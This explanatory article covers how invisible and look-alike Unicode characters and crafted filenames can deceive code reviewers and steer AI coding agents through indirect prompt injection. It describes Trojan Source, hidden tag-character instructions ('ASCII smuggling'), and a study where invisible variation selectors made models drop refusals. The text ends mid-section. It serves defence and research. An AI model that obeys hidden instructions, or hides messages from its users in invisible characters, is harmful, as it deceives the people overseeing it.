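# How invisible and deceptive characters in filenames and code can steer AI coding agents

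## What are deceptive characters, and how does a coding agent come to read them?

Deceptive characters are characters in filenames, source files or other project text that different people and programs can interpret differently. For example, a Cyrillic letter can look Latin on the screen, and some characters take up bytes but no visible space. A filename can look ordinary to a person, yet a program may split it in two. Programmers have long encountered such mismatches as accidents, and sometimes as attacks on code reviewers.

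A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that reads a project, edits files and runs commands through tools. The model learns about the project mostly through text, including the code and workspace metadata such as filenames, folder listings and branch names. Anyone who can add a file to the project can therefore get text into the model's input, possibly without a human reviewer noticing.

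### From bytes to shapes, and from bytes to tokens

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, gives every character a number called a code point. Programmers write code points in hexadecimal after "U+", so the small Latin letter a is U+0061. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure* chapter puts the number of available code points at 1,114,112. An encoding turns code points into bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the internet, ASCII characters (unaccented English letters, digits and basic punctuation) take one byte each, and all others take two, three or four.

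To display a file, software converts its bytes to code points and then renders them by picking a glyph, a shape from a font, for each character or group of characters. The Unicode standard leaves the shapes to font makers, so the same file may look different in two programs, and two different files may look identical. In most fonts, a Latin "o", a Cyrillic "о" and a Greek omicron look the same. The Unicode Consortium accepts this ambiguity because the three letters belong to different scripts and many older encodings already gave them separate codes.

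Characters can appear on the screen in a different order from the one in the file. Unicode text is stored in memory in logical order, roughly the order in which a person types it, and a display algorithm determines where each character appears. For example, when an English sentence contains a Hebrew phrase, the first Hebrew letter in the file appears at the right-hand end of that phrase.

A language model receives text through a tokenizer, which splits the text into units and replaces each unit with an integer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of how OpenAI's agent works, describes these integers as positions in the model's vocabulary. This process uses no font or display algorithm, so a character isn't lost just because it has no visible shape. Whether the tokenizer splits it into anything the model can use is a separate question.

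*Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, links to a harmless demonstration file that appears as two square brackets with nothing between them. A short script that prints the name of each character found twelve more, which spell the blog's name. One commenter listed the file's 51 bytes, which include four for each hidden character. Other commenters saw a row of accented letters and boxes because their browsers had detected the wrong encoding. Whether the brackets look empty therefore depends on the software displaying the file.

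### The character families and what they are for

Almost all the characters that attackers misuse have honest work to do, and this is the main obstacle to simply deleting them.

Bidi controls are invisible characters that change the left-to-right or right-to-left order of nearby text. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* lists twelve. Three act like an invisible letter with a strong direction. The other nine open or close a stretch of text and set, isolate or override its direction. For example, if an English sentence ends with a Hebrew exclamation, the display algorithm may put the exclamation mark at the wrong end of the Hebrew, because the exclamation mark has no direction of its own. Adding a right-to-left mark after it corrects its position. In source code, bidi controls can make a reviewer see text in a different order from the one the compiler processes, as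 in the Trojan Source attack that researchers published in 2021.

Homoglyphs are characters that look identical or very similar to other characters. They are ordinary letters with no special function, and they cause trouble even without an attacker. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), a technical standard for people who build programming languages and editors, describes a programmer who wants to name a class with "HTTP" followed by the Russian word for "response". The programmer types the Russian word's first letter, an O, before switching keyboards, which leaves a Latin O in a Cyrillic word. Later references to the class, typed correctly, fail to compile, and "no amount of time spent looking at the code will reveal" the mistake.

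Zero-width characters control how text is displayed without adding a visible gap. The zero-width space shows where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put spaces between words. The zero-width non-joiner keeps two letters from connecting, which Persian spelling sometimes requires, and the zero-width joiner signals that they should connect. In some Indian scripts these joiners can change what a word says, so the Unicode Consortium warns against filtering them blindly. The byte order mark, which is also invisible, often appears at the start of a text file to identify its encoding. A scanner that flags every invisible character will therefore flag many harmless files.

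There are 97 tag characters, most of which mirror the ASCII characters one for one. The Consortium first meant them for labelling the language of a passage. It later deprecated that use and brought most of them back for emoji, where a hidden sequence of tags can turn a plain black flag into the flag of Scotland. The designers reasoned that software could easily skip the tags, because they "express only tag values and never textual content itself". Software that follows the standard treats tags this way, but a language model won't necessarily do so. The hidden blog name above consists entirely of tag characters.

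A variation selector specifies a particular appearance for the character before it. For instance, one selector placed after the number sign specifies the emoji version. Others distinguish forms of Mongolian letters or Chinese characters. The Unicode Consortium approves only the combinations on three published lists. In any other combination, a selector has no effect on the display, so a file can contain selectors that nobody sees. Normalization, which converts equivalent encodings to one standard form, does not remove them.

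MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, adds private-use characters. Unicode leaves the meaning of these characters for users to agree on privately, and East Asian computer users often need them to define their own characters. Software typically shows a blank when the font has no shape for one. MITRE's example is GlassWorm, malware that used them to hide its code in editors. GlassWorm didn't need a language model to understand the hidden text, since a conventional program can decode it.

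In filenames, even visible characters can cause trouble. A shell, the program that interprets typed commands, treats some characters as syntax. Without quotation marks, it splits "annual report.txt" into two names, "annual" and "report.txt". In an unquoted "R&D notes.txt", it ends one command at the ampersand and starts another. Linux and macOS also allow a line break in a filename, which makes a program that expects one name per line count one file as two. Spaces and ampersands are normal in filenames, but line breaks have hardly any legitimate use. Quotation marks around the name prevent all the shell problems, but the program or model writing the command must include them.

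### One session, step by step

The harness is the ordinary software between the project and the model. It builds the model's prompt, runs its tools and asks the user for approval. Bolin describes how this sequence worked in Codex in January 2026.

After the user starts Codex in a project folder, the harness prepares a message about file permissions and network access, and adds any instructions from the user's configuration. It then gathers instructions from several other places, including AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents working on the project. The contents of this file go above the user's message, as ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* also notes. The harness next adds a short description of the environment, with the path of the current folder and the name of the shell, and then the user's request.

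The harness sends all this to the model, which outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the folder or print a file. The harness runs the command, appends its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user. Each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one, so a line from a file read at the third step is still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

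Harnesses differ in when they give the model filenames. Codex starts with the folder's path and supplies the names inside it only when the model requests them. Roo Code, an open-source agent, has included them automatically. Code quoted in a GitHub discussion, *Significantly reduce token use and LLM confusion*, adds a list of up to 200 files to the prompt. Claude Code supplies the current Git branch, recent commits and the repository's status, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. Git's status output names new and changed files. Claude Code puts this information at the end of the system prompt, the harness's own opening instructions. A contributor's branch name, commit message or filename can therefore reach the model before the user's first request.

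The user's request is a small part of what the model receives. In Anthropic's illustrative session, about 7,850 tokens load before the user's 45-token request. Of those 7,850, 1,800 come from CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file for Claude Code. None of this material appears in the terminal. When the agent then reads a source file, the terminal shows only a line with the file's name, while the file's 2,400 tokens of content go to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says the agent can also use a repository's AGENTS.md in place of a CLAUDE.md. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar project and starts an agent in it may therefore load a stranger's instructions along with the code.

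### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. In *SoK*, a survey of how such attacks work, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) divide the model's input into a system prompt, a user message and data (tool outputs, documents and web pages). The model should follow the system prompt and the user message and treat the data only as material to work on. In direct injection the attacker writes the user message, while in indirect injection the attacker's text is in the data. Indirect injection is the usual case for a coding agent, whose user is typically the victim.

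All of these parts reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Once a compiler's grammar marks a sentence as a comment, nothing in that sentence can run. A language model has no equivalent rule, so any token in its context can in principle influence its next action. A coding agent needs this flexibility to act on what it reads, such as an error message. Developers label each part of the prompt with a role and train models to give some roles more weight, but this is a learned tendency, and Damianakis and Psounis cite measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data. They report that OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both said publicly that the problem can be contained but not solved.

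A message's role doesn't always match how much its contents should be trusted, either. Damianakis and Psounis use vendors' documents to rank sources by authority, giving tool output none and a user's message a medium amount. According to Bolin, Codex gives the instructions it collects from files the same "user" role as what the person types. So a sentence in a project's README, which the model reads through a tool, should have no authority, while the same sentence in AGENTS.md has the authority of a user's request, even if the same stranger wrote both files.

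Influencing an agent is still far from controlling it. Only about 2% of the distinct attacks that people submitted to two public competitions in the survey's data achieved their aim. Hiding the text keeps the user from noticing the attempt, but it does not make the wording more persuasive. Damianakis and Psounis accordingly class tricks that hide text from people as a matter of delivery, separate from how an attack is built. Some deceptive characters can do damage without an injection, while the model follows only its user's instructions. For example, a shell may split a filename, or an agent may open a look-alike file.

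Programs with fixed rules can also disagree with a person about what a text contains. Leroy and Davis give a C program in which a comment and a safety check appear on separate lines. The character between them is a line separator that the editor honours and the compiler does not, so for the compiler the check is part of the comment and never runs. The five readers of project text treat even simple cases differently:

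| Reader | An invisible character | A look-alike letter | A space in a filename |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Usually sees nothing | Sees the familiar letter | Sees one name of two words |
| Compiler | Keeps it inside text strings; elsewhere the language's rules decide whether to accept, ignore or reject it | Treats the word as a different identifier, if the language allows the letter | Accepts it in a quoted file path |
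| Shell | Keeps most of them as ordinary parts of a word | Passes on a different name | Splits the name in two unless it is quoted |
| File system | Usually stores it as part of the name | Stores a separate file | Stores it like any other character |
| Model | Receives tokens for it, unless software removes it first | Usually receives different tokens from those for the familiar letter | Receives it as text, and must quote the name in any command it writes |

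## How do reordered text and look-alike letters deceive people, and do they deceive models?

Most software projects rely on a person to review each proposed change before it becomes part of the code. In November 2021, *Trojan Source*, by Boucher and Anderson of the University of Cambridge, showed that a source file can display one program to the reviewer while the compiler builds a different one. They presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. The attack works even when the compiler correctly follows the characters in the file.

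The attacker has to get text into the project, for example by proposing a change to it or to a package it uses. Posting a code sample online may be enough, because bidi controls survive copying and pasting in most browsers, editors and operating systems.

### Stored order and screen order

A bidi control called the right-to-left override (RLO) forces the text after it to run from right to left, until a closing control (PDF) ends its effect. Suppose a file contains these five characters, with names standing in for the two invisible ones:

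RLO a b c PDF

The screen shows "cba", but the file still holds a, b, c, and a program reads them in that order. Boucher and Anderson give this example with another control, the right-to-left isolate (RLI). But Latin letters keep their left-to-right direction inside an isolate, so reversing them one by one requires the override.

Isolates are better suited to moving whole blocks, because the display algorithm positions everything inside an isolate as one unit. If "abc" and "def" are each in a left-to-right isolate, and both are inside a right-to-left isolate, the screen shows "def" before "abc", with the letters in each block still in their usual order. An attacker can nest isolates to display the pieces of a line in almost any order. The effect ends at the next line break.

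Bidi controls in code usually cause a syntax error, but most languages accept any characters in comments, which the compiler skips, and in strings, the quoted text that a program handles as data. The display algorithm ignores where a comment or string ends, so a control inside one can change where the neighbouring code appears. The attacker's main difficulty is finding an arrangement that still looks like a sensible program.

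### The three published techniques

In an early return, a working "return" instruction looks like part of a comment. This instruction ends a function, so nothing after it in the function runs. Boucher and Anderson's Python example is a function that subtracts money from a bank account. On the screen, "return" looks like the last word of the function's written description, so a reviewer would expect a withdrawal of 50 to reduce a balance of 100 to 50. In the file, "return" comes just after the description, so Python leaves the function before the subtraction and the balance stays at 100.

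Commenting-out makes part of a comment look like active code. In the C example, a check that the user is an administrator appears to guard a message meant only for administrators, but the check is inside a comment, so the program prints the message for everyone. After publication, open-source contributors suggested a variant without reordering, in which an invisible character breaks up the marker that should close a comment. The compiler then treats the lines below as part of the comment.

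A stretched string contains text that appears to be outside its quotation marks. The JavaScript example seems to compare the user's access level with the word "user". The apparent comment after that word is part of the string, so the two values don't match and the program treats an ordinary user as an administrator. A zero-width space or a look-alike letter in the string would also make the comparison fail.

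### Look-alike names

The homoglyph attack uses look-alike letters instead of reordering text. Boucher and Anderson wrote two functions that both appeared to be called sayHello, one with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic letter that looks like it. Calling the Cyrillic version printed "Goodbye, World!". They also describe a more harmful version, in which a look-alike of hashPassword, a function that scrambles a password before storage, could return the correct result while sending the original password to an attacker. According to the Trojan Source website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, the attacker could define such a function in a package that the victim's program imports.

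Boucher and Anderson tested software and did not measure how often human reviewers miss these tricks, but a later case suggests that reviewers do miss them. curl's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) describes an exercise by James Fuller, who contributes to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Fuller submitted a large clean-up of some scripts in which one letter of a web address was a look-alike. No reviewer or automated check flagged it. When the project reproduced a similar change on GitHub, the website marked the line as different, but the old and new versions looked identical. A reviewer who expected other edits on that line would have had little reason to investigate.

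### The languages and tools affected

When the news broke, The Record's *new trojan source attack impacts compilers for most programming languages* reported that the attack worked in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The conference paper adds SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. In each language, Boucher and Anderson built a program that printed a message for administrators, though it appeared to print nothing.

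Some combinations of language and technique looked more natural than others. An early return in C, for example, left a visible clue, because reversing the marker that closes a comment produces the marker that opens one. Python and SQL left no such clue with any of the techniques. Solidity's compiler already rejected overrides but accepted isolates, which were enough for the attack. The experiments also worked with two text standards other than Unicode, one Chinese and one Israeli.

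Functions with look-alike names (homoglyphs) worked in ten of the twelve languages, all but assembly and Solidity. In C and C++, the result depended on the compiler, and GNU's compilers rejected the look-alike name. Rust's compiler accepted it with a warning. Invisible characters in function names worked much less often because most compilers rejected them.

In October 2021 Boucher and Anderson opened their examples in ten code editors and on the code-hosting websites GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab, using Windows, macOS and Ubuntu Linux. Visual Studio Code and Atom displayed the deceptive order on all three systems, and so did the websites in Chrome and Firefox. Safari displayed the code in a wrong order, but not the intended one. Sublime Text ignored the bidi controls, while IntelliJ made them visible. The homoglyphs looked normal everywhere except for a missing character in Eclipse and a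 garbled one in vim, both on Windows.

GitHub also helped look for earlier use of the bidi attack by searching more than a billion commits, or saved changes, from January to mid-October 2021 for unclosed bidi controls in comments and strings. The search matched 7,444 commits, which led to 2,096 files that were still public. Boucher and Anderson found that 98.8% of the results were false positives, such as malformed strings in right-to-left languages. The rest included deliberately unreadable JavaScript, tools for disguising file extensions, and a security scanner's own example of swapped text. None of the cases they describe is a confirmed attack on a software project. Members of the Rust project searched every package ever submitted to its public collection and found no sign of exploitation.

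### The disclosure and the argument over it

Boucher and Anderson sent their first confidential reports on 25 July 2021 and gave suppliers 99 days to prepare. Nine of the nineteen organisations they contacted eventually committed to a patch. Five paid rewards, which averaged about $2,246. Some recipients closed the report immediately because the problem didn't resemble a familiar type of flaw. Naming a specific product at risk was the best way to get a response.

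On 18 October MITRE issued CVE-2021-42574 for the bidi attack and CVE-2021-42694 for the homoglyph attack. The CVE list is the standard catalogue of publicly known security flaws. MITRE assigned both identifiers to the Unicode specification, not to a particular compiler or editor. Suppliers disagreed about who should act. Rust's developers changed their compiler to reject unescaped bidi controls, whereas the Java team considered the attack a problem for code editors.

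On the day the paper came out, the programmer Russ Cox denied in *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021) that the attack was new, invisible to reviewers or an immediate threat. As the security company Kaspersky summarises his argument, the syntax highlighting in many editors, which colours comments and code, reveals the trick, and careful checking of the code would make changes to compilers unnecessary.

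Cox was largely right that the underlying techniques were not new. Kaspersky traces the problem with Unicode controls in code to at least 2017, and Boucher and Anderson cite a 2011 report of criminals using the right-to-left override to disguise email attachments. Boucher and Anderson added a way to rearrange code so that both the displayed and actual versions were valid programs. Cox's argument about highlighting is weaker, because they found odd colours only in some editors and for some attacks. A cursor may also jump unexpectedly as it moves through a reordered line, but they doubted that most developers would notice either sign. In curl's exercise, colouring comments would not have helped, because the changed letter was in an address.

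### What reaches the model

The idea for Trojan Source came from earlier attacks on language-processing software. *Trojan Source*, the announcement on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, says the team had used bidi controls and homoglyphs to disrupt toxic-content filters and machine translation. The bidi attack on those systems scrambled the text in the file, rather than the text on screen as Trojan Source does, and the controls made it look normal to a person.

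A Trojan Source file contains valid code, and the control characters change only the order in which it is displayed. A model receives the code in the same order as the compiler, with extra tokens for the control characters. In the bank example, the return instruction comes before the subtraction in the model's input, just as it does for Python. The model should therefore have a better chance than a human reviewer of working out what the program does. An agent that reads the code from a screenshot loses this advantage, because the image shows the deceptive order.

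A homoglyph does change the model's input. Latin a is U+0061, which UTF-8 stores as the single byte 61 in hexadecimal. Cyrillic а is U+0430, which is too large for UTF-8's one-byte form, so UTF-8 stores it as two bytes, D0 and B0. The word "admin" therefore takes five bytes in Latin letters and six with a Cyrillic а.

Swapping in a look-alike letter can affect more than one token. Tokenizers store common sequences of letters as single tokens, and a letter from another alphabet interrupts the sequence. In *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, the blogger paultendo gives the example of "assumes", which is normally one token but splits into several when its first letter is Cyrillic. The post also cites a study called SilverSpeak, in which replacing 10% of the characters in a text changed 70% of the tokens that an OpenAI tokenizer produced.

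The size of the effect depends on the tokenizer, since some have more Cyrillic in their vocabularies than others. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) found that Llama 4's tokenizer needed 1.68 times as many tokens per word for Ukrainian as for English, the lowest ratio among the seven tokenizers it could compare.

A model can understand a word even when it is split into unfamiliar tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary text split into unusual tokens. Models trained to follow instructions treated it much like misspelled text and still replied fluently. Models without this training also understood the text, but tended to imitate the apparent misspellings and lapse into nonsense. The experiments did not replace any letters with look-alikes, so the results apply to homoglyphs only by analogy. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical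 Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this ability varies considerably with the language, model and task.

### Experiments with reordered code

There is little direct evidence on how models read deceptive code. The main controlled study, *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024), tested three OpenAI models on 300 JavaScript solutions to programming exercises. The models had to say whether each solution matched a description of its exercise. They could answer only "Yes" or "No", and the expected answer was always "Yes".

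Wen and colleagues then altered between 20% and 100% of each solution while keeping its appearance the same. In the reordering test, they stored a stretch of the code backwards and added bidi controls that made it display normally. In the homoglyph test, they replaced letters with exact look-alikes. The models answered "Yes" to every unaltered solution, but much less often to the altered ones:

| Model version | "Yes" with 20% reordered | "Yes" with 100% reordered | "Yes" with 20% homoglyphs | "Yes" with 100% homoglyphs |
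|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 72.7% | 16.3% | 86.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 46.3% | 22.0% | 84.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The homoglyph percentages refer only to characters that have an exact look-alike, so these tests changed fewer characters overall. This makes it hard to say which kind of alteration confuses a model more.

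GPT-4o's sharp drop in score may reflect caution rather than lost ability. Wen and colleagues infer that the model detected the special characters and refused to approve the code, possibly because of a fixed safeguard. They acknowledge that a one-word answer doesn't show why the model gave it. "No" is also a defensible answer when the code is stored backwards, since such code would not work. Because every description was correct, a model that always said "Yes" would have scored perfectly without understanding anything.

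The reordering test also differs from a Trojan Source attack. Wen and colleagues gave the models scrambled code that looked normal to people, whereas a Trojan Source file gives the model code that a compiler would accept. The falling scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would notice an early return.

The blogger devansh ran a more direct but informal test with the Python bank program, described in *Trojan War against State-of-the-Art LLMs*. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all predicted the output of the ordinary version correctly. devansh then tried the Trojan Source version on more than ten models, and only Grok 2 passed. ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot and DeepSeek R1 were among those that failed. The post is undated, but the test must have taken place in 2025 or later because it included DeepSeek R1.

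Reordering on the screen can't explain these failures if the models received the file's contents unchanged. The models may have relied on the program's resemblance to many ordinary examples, in which a function called subtract_funds does subtract funds. The prompt may have encouraged this by calling the program syntactically correct and asking for the output with no explanation, which left a model that noticed the strange characters no permitted way to mention them. The test used only one program and one prompt, so it shows that models can miss the trick but can't usefully estimate how often they do. Newer models might well do better, particularly because an agent can run the program and see the balance.

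### Experiments with look-alike letters

More recent models have read look-alikes in ordinary prose very well. In *The new DDoS*, paultendo tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded, on contracts and medical instructions. One contract spelled words such as "not" with look-alike letters, and missing such a word could turn unlimited liability into limited liability. Both models interpreted every altered word correctly in all five runs. They still interpreted every clause correctly when paultendo replaced 57% of the lower-case letters with look-alikes, although GPT-5.2's prompt grew from 881 tokens to 4,567.

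When asked to review the contract with the altered words, Sonnet flagged a problem in four of five runs and GPT-5.2 in none. The review prompt did not mention tampering, and GPT-5.2 listed all the substitutions when asked about it.

These tests were small, and paultendo promotes a software library for detecting look-alikes. Prose also provides unusually good clues. A reader who knows how contracts work can often guess a missing "not", but context seldom reveals a missing digit. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many homoglyphs and restore the usual character, but fail on others. Google's Gemini, for example, did not recognise a form of the digit 7 that people can read easily. The researchers selected characters that models failed to identify, so their examples do not show how often models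 usually fail.

Homoglyphs cause more trouble for software that depends more directly on particular tokens. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text based on RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. Replacing 20% of the characters with homoglyphs reduced its detection rate from 100% to 59%. Results from such a detector are therefore a poor guide to how a large chat model will read the same text, and vice versa.

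The choice of tokenizer makes some difference. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 small models that differed only in their tokenizers, then tested them on simple questions containing homoglyphs, typing errors, scanning errors and spacing mistakes. Accuracy on the English questions fell by 10% to 19%, depending on the tokenizer. These figures combine all kinds of noise, so the share due to homoglyphs is unclear. The researchers left out programming tasks because models of this size performed too inconsistently on them.

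A model's success with look-alike letters in prose may even be a sign that it will misread code. A model that correctly reads an altered "liability" in a contract as the ordinary word might also read the Cyrillic version of sayHello as the Latin one, which would be a mistake because the compiler treats them as different functions. A useful test on code would have to check whether the model can tell the two names apart, which neither paultendo's scoring nor that of Wen and colleagues measures.

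### When a person approves code that the agent read differently

Suppose a proposed change calls an attacker's function whose name looks like hashPassword but contains a look-alike letter, and a person asks an agent to review it. The person will read the name as hashPassword. If the model silently restores the usual letter, as GPT-5.2 did with contracts, it will describe the real hashPassword, even though the compiled code calls the attacker's function. The agent's description would then match what the person sees, making them less likely to investigate. How often this would happen in practice is unknown.

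The agent's tools may not reveal the mistake either. A text search for the usual spelling will miss the look-alike, as paultendo points out for documents, so an agent that searches for every use of hashPassword could get an incomplete list without knowing it. If it later tries to call the look-alike function, it may write the name in ordinary Latin letters and call the wrong function. The Russian class name that Leroy and Davis describe caused the same kind of error without an attacker.

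In a bidi attack, a person may dismiss a correct report from an agent. An agent that follows the stored order may report that the bank function returns before it subtracts anything. On the screen, the return seems to be part of the description, so the person may mistake the report for a model's error and approve the change.

Wen and colleagues note that copying code from a website or chat into an editor can remove or convert special characters. The program someone runs may then differ from the text the model reviewed, even though both look the same.

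These problems become more serious as people delegate more of the review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should take over inspection from people, but concedes that a model may silently approve a change where an unsure human reviewer would usually speak up. It recommends training agents to report uncertainty and abstain when necessary. This would help when a model is uncertain about a character, but less when it confidently reads a look-alike as the usual letter.

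## Can a model read and obey text that no screen shows?

Unlike look-alike letters, invisible characters leave nothing on the screen to inspect, so a reviewer has no reason to wonder what they mean to a model. Hidden text can influence an agent only if it reaches the model as tokens and the model works out what they mean and acts on them. Many tests record only whether the model acted, which makes it easy to confuse a model that can't read hidden text with one that reads it and ignores it.

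### How a tokenizer handles a character with no shape

Some older tokenizers have a fixed list of words and characters, and replace anything else with a marker for "unknown". Most current ones avoid this by working on bytes. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) explains that a byte-level tokenizer converts text into bytes, in a format such as UTF-8, and then groups those bytes into tokens. Only 256 different bytes exist, so a vocabulary that includes all of them can represent any Unicode character, whether or not a font can draw it.

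Longer tokens come from a training process called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes, finds the pair that occurs together most often in a large collection of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. After many thousands of repetitions, a common English word is usually a single token, while a rare character may still take several. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes this effect in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Each Devanagari character takes three bytes, and it becomes three tokens if the training text contained too little Devanagari for the process to join those bytes. GPT-4o and Llama 3 both use byte-level tokenizers of this kind.

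An invisible character goes through the same process. Suppose someone puts a zero-width space in the middle of "main", the name of the function where many programs start. The screen still shows four letters, but the file holds five code points and seven bytes:

| | First letter | Second letter | Hidden character | Third letter | Fourth letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the screen | m | a | nothing | i | n |
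| Code point | U+006D | U+0061 | U+200B | U+0069 | U+006E |
| UTF-8 bytes | 6D | 61 | E2 80 8B | 69 | 6E |

A zero-width space inside "main", like a look-alike letter, prevents a tokenizer from using its single token for the word. The tokenizer might instead produce "ma", the zero-width space and "in". The model then receives an unusual sequence, and nothing indicates that a person would see the ordinary word.

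Spammers have used the same effect against email filters. Microsoft (2026) found a phishing campaign that put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". A rule for finding tag characters matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. In the emails that Microsoft examined, the characters broke up words that a filter might recognise and carried no hidden message. Microsoft explains that a filter's tokenizer could split "funding" into "fun", an unexpected character and "ding". Microsoft's software still flagged over 99% of the messages because of other signals, such as the sender's reputation.

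### Token counts for variation selectors

Variation selectors, the invisible characters that choose the appearance of the character before them, show how much detail can survive tokenization. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, looked up all 256 selectors in the tokenizers of six models. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of selectors:

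| Tokenizer | One token | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1 | 15 | 4 | 236 |
| Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 240 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2 | 0 | 14 | 240 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 16 | 7 | 233 | 0 |

The figure of 240 is the number of newer selectors in Unicode, which take four bytes each in UTF-8, while the 16 older ones take three. The tokenizers of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral evidently have no multi-byte tokens for the newer selectors, so they use one token per byte. The few selectors with their own token are probably those that often appear in ordinary text, such as the one that requests the emoji version of a symbol.

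Different selectors also produce different tokens. Gao and colleagues list the tokens for three of the newer selectors. In GPT-4's tokenizer, all three begin with the same two tokens, but each ends with a different pair. The model therefore receives enough information to tell them apart, even though a person sees no difference when they follow an ordinary letter.

Invisible characters can affect a model even when they don't spell anything. Gao and colleagues added randomly chosen selectors to 50 harmful requests and measured how often four open models, all now old, gave a harmful answer. The rate rose from 0% to 16% for Vicuna and from 12% to 28% for Mistral, while Llama 3.1 stayed at 0%. When the researchers searched for effective sequences instead, the rate was at least 80% for every model. The selectors made the models less likely to refuse, but they didn't spell out a hidden sentence,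 so the results don't show that a model can understand one.

### Tokenizers that clean the text first

A tokenizer can also change text before splitting it. The tokenizer program described in *SentencePiece* (2018) applies NFKC normalization by default, which turns the wide Latin letters found in some Japanese text into ordinary ones. Of the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues studied, 11 have tokens for zero-width characters, and ByT5's, which works on single bytes, keeps all three bytes of each character. Only the tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM, two older multilingual models, replace or remove them. Normalization alone doesn't explain the difference, because the tokenizers of Qwen 3 and Aya apply NFC and still keep zero-width characters.

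Developers of coding models have good reason not to clean text heavily. The mBERT and XGLM tokenizers also reduce tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space, which often prevents a model from understanding code, according to Altıntaş and colleagues. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line show which block it belongs to. An agent that rewrites a file must also reproduce the parts it didn't intend to change, and it can't reproduce characters that its tokenizer discarded.

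However, keeping the characters can make text harder for a model to understand. When Altıntaş and colleagues inserted zero-width characters into simple questions, their models' accuracy fell by an average of 24% in Farsi but hardly changed in Chinese. Ordinary Farsi spelling requires some of these characters, so misplaced ones may be more disruptive there. The loss in Farsi ranged from 9% for the model with mBERT's tokenizer to 38% for the one with Qwen 3's. But the model with XGLM's tokenizer, which replaces or removes the characters as mBERT's does, lost 19%, more than two of the models that kept them.

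A chat website, a harness or an API (the interface through which other programs use a model) may filter text before the tokenizer runs. Even a full description of the tokenizer is therefore not enough to determine what the model receives, and two products based on the same model can react differently to the same file.

### The discovery that models understand tag characters

In January 2024 Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that ChatGPT could follow an instruction written entirely in tag characters. The pasted text looked ordinary, but the hidden part made ChatGPT create a picture with the image generator DALL-E. Cisco dates the post to 11 January. Three days later, Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, described the demonstration and introduced a tool for writing and revealing such text. A few weeks after that, Rehberger's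 follow-up, Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions*, pointed out that models could also write tag characters. A reply could therefore contain information that the user didn't see.

In an Ars Technica article quoted by Language Log, the researcher Joseph Thacker said that GPT-4 and Claude Opus could both understand the invisible text, so the ability wasn't limited to ChatGPT. The models needed no explanation of the code, and they apparently treated a tag character much like the visible letter it mirrors.

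Rehberger suggested that the models had encountered tag characters in their training data. The way UTF-8 stores these characters may also have made them easier to learn. In the Language Log demonstration file, each hidden letter takes four bytes. The first three are always the same, and the last increases by one with each letter of the alphabet. If a model receives these bytes as separate tokens, the last token alone identifies the letter, which makes the code very simple. Both explanations remain conjectures, since neither comes from examining a model's training data or internal workings.

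Other hidden encodings do not map directly to the alphabet as tags do. Some use variation selectors to represent bytes, and others use two invisible characters for the 0 and 1 of binary code. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, a 2025 post, notes that many models interpret tags directly. With the other encodings, a prompt can tell the model how to decode the text, or the model can use a tool. Rehberger noted that some models could already decode the text without tools, and expected them to become more reliable. *Ascii Smuggling*, a documentation page for garak, a program that tests models for weaknesses, notes that some models decode hidden text and others do not.

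The same ability has benign uses. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes putting tag characters, which students can't see, in the instructions for a school assignment to help teachers detect answers copied from a chatbot.

### The Reverse CAPTCHA experiment

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for computer programs. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested the opposite case, where a model may be able to read something that a person can't see.

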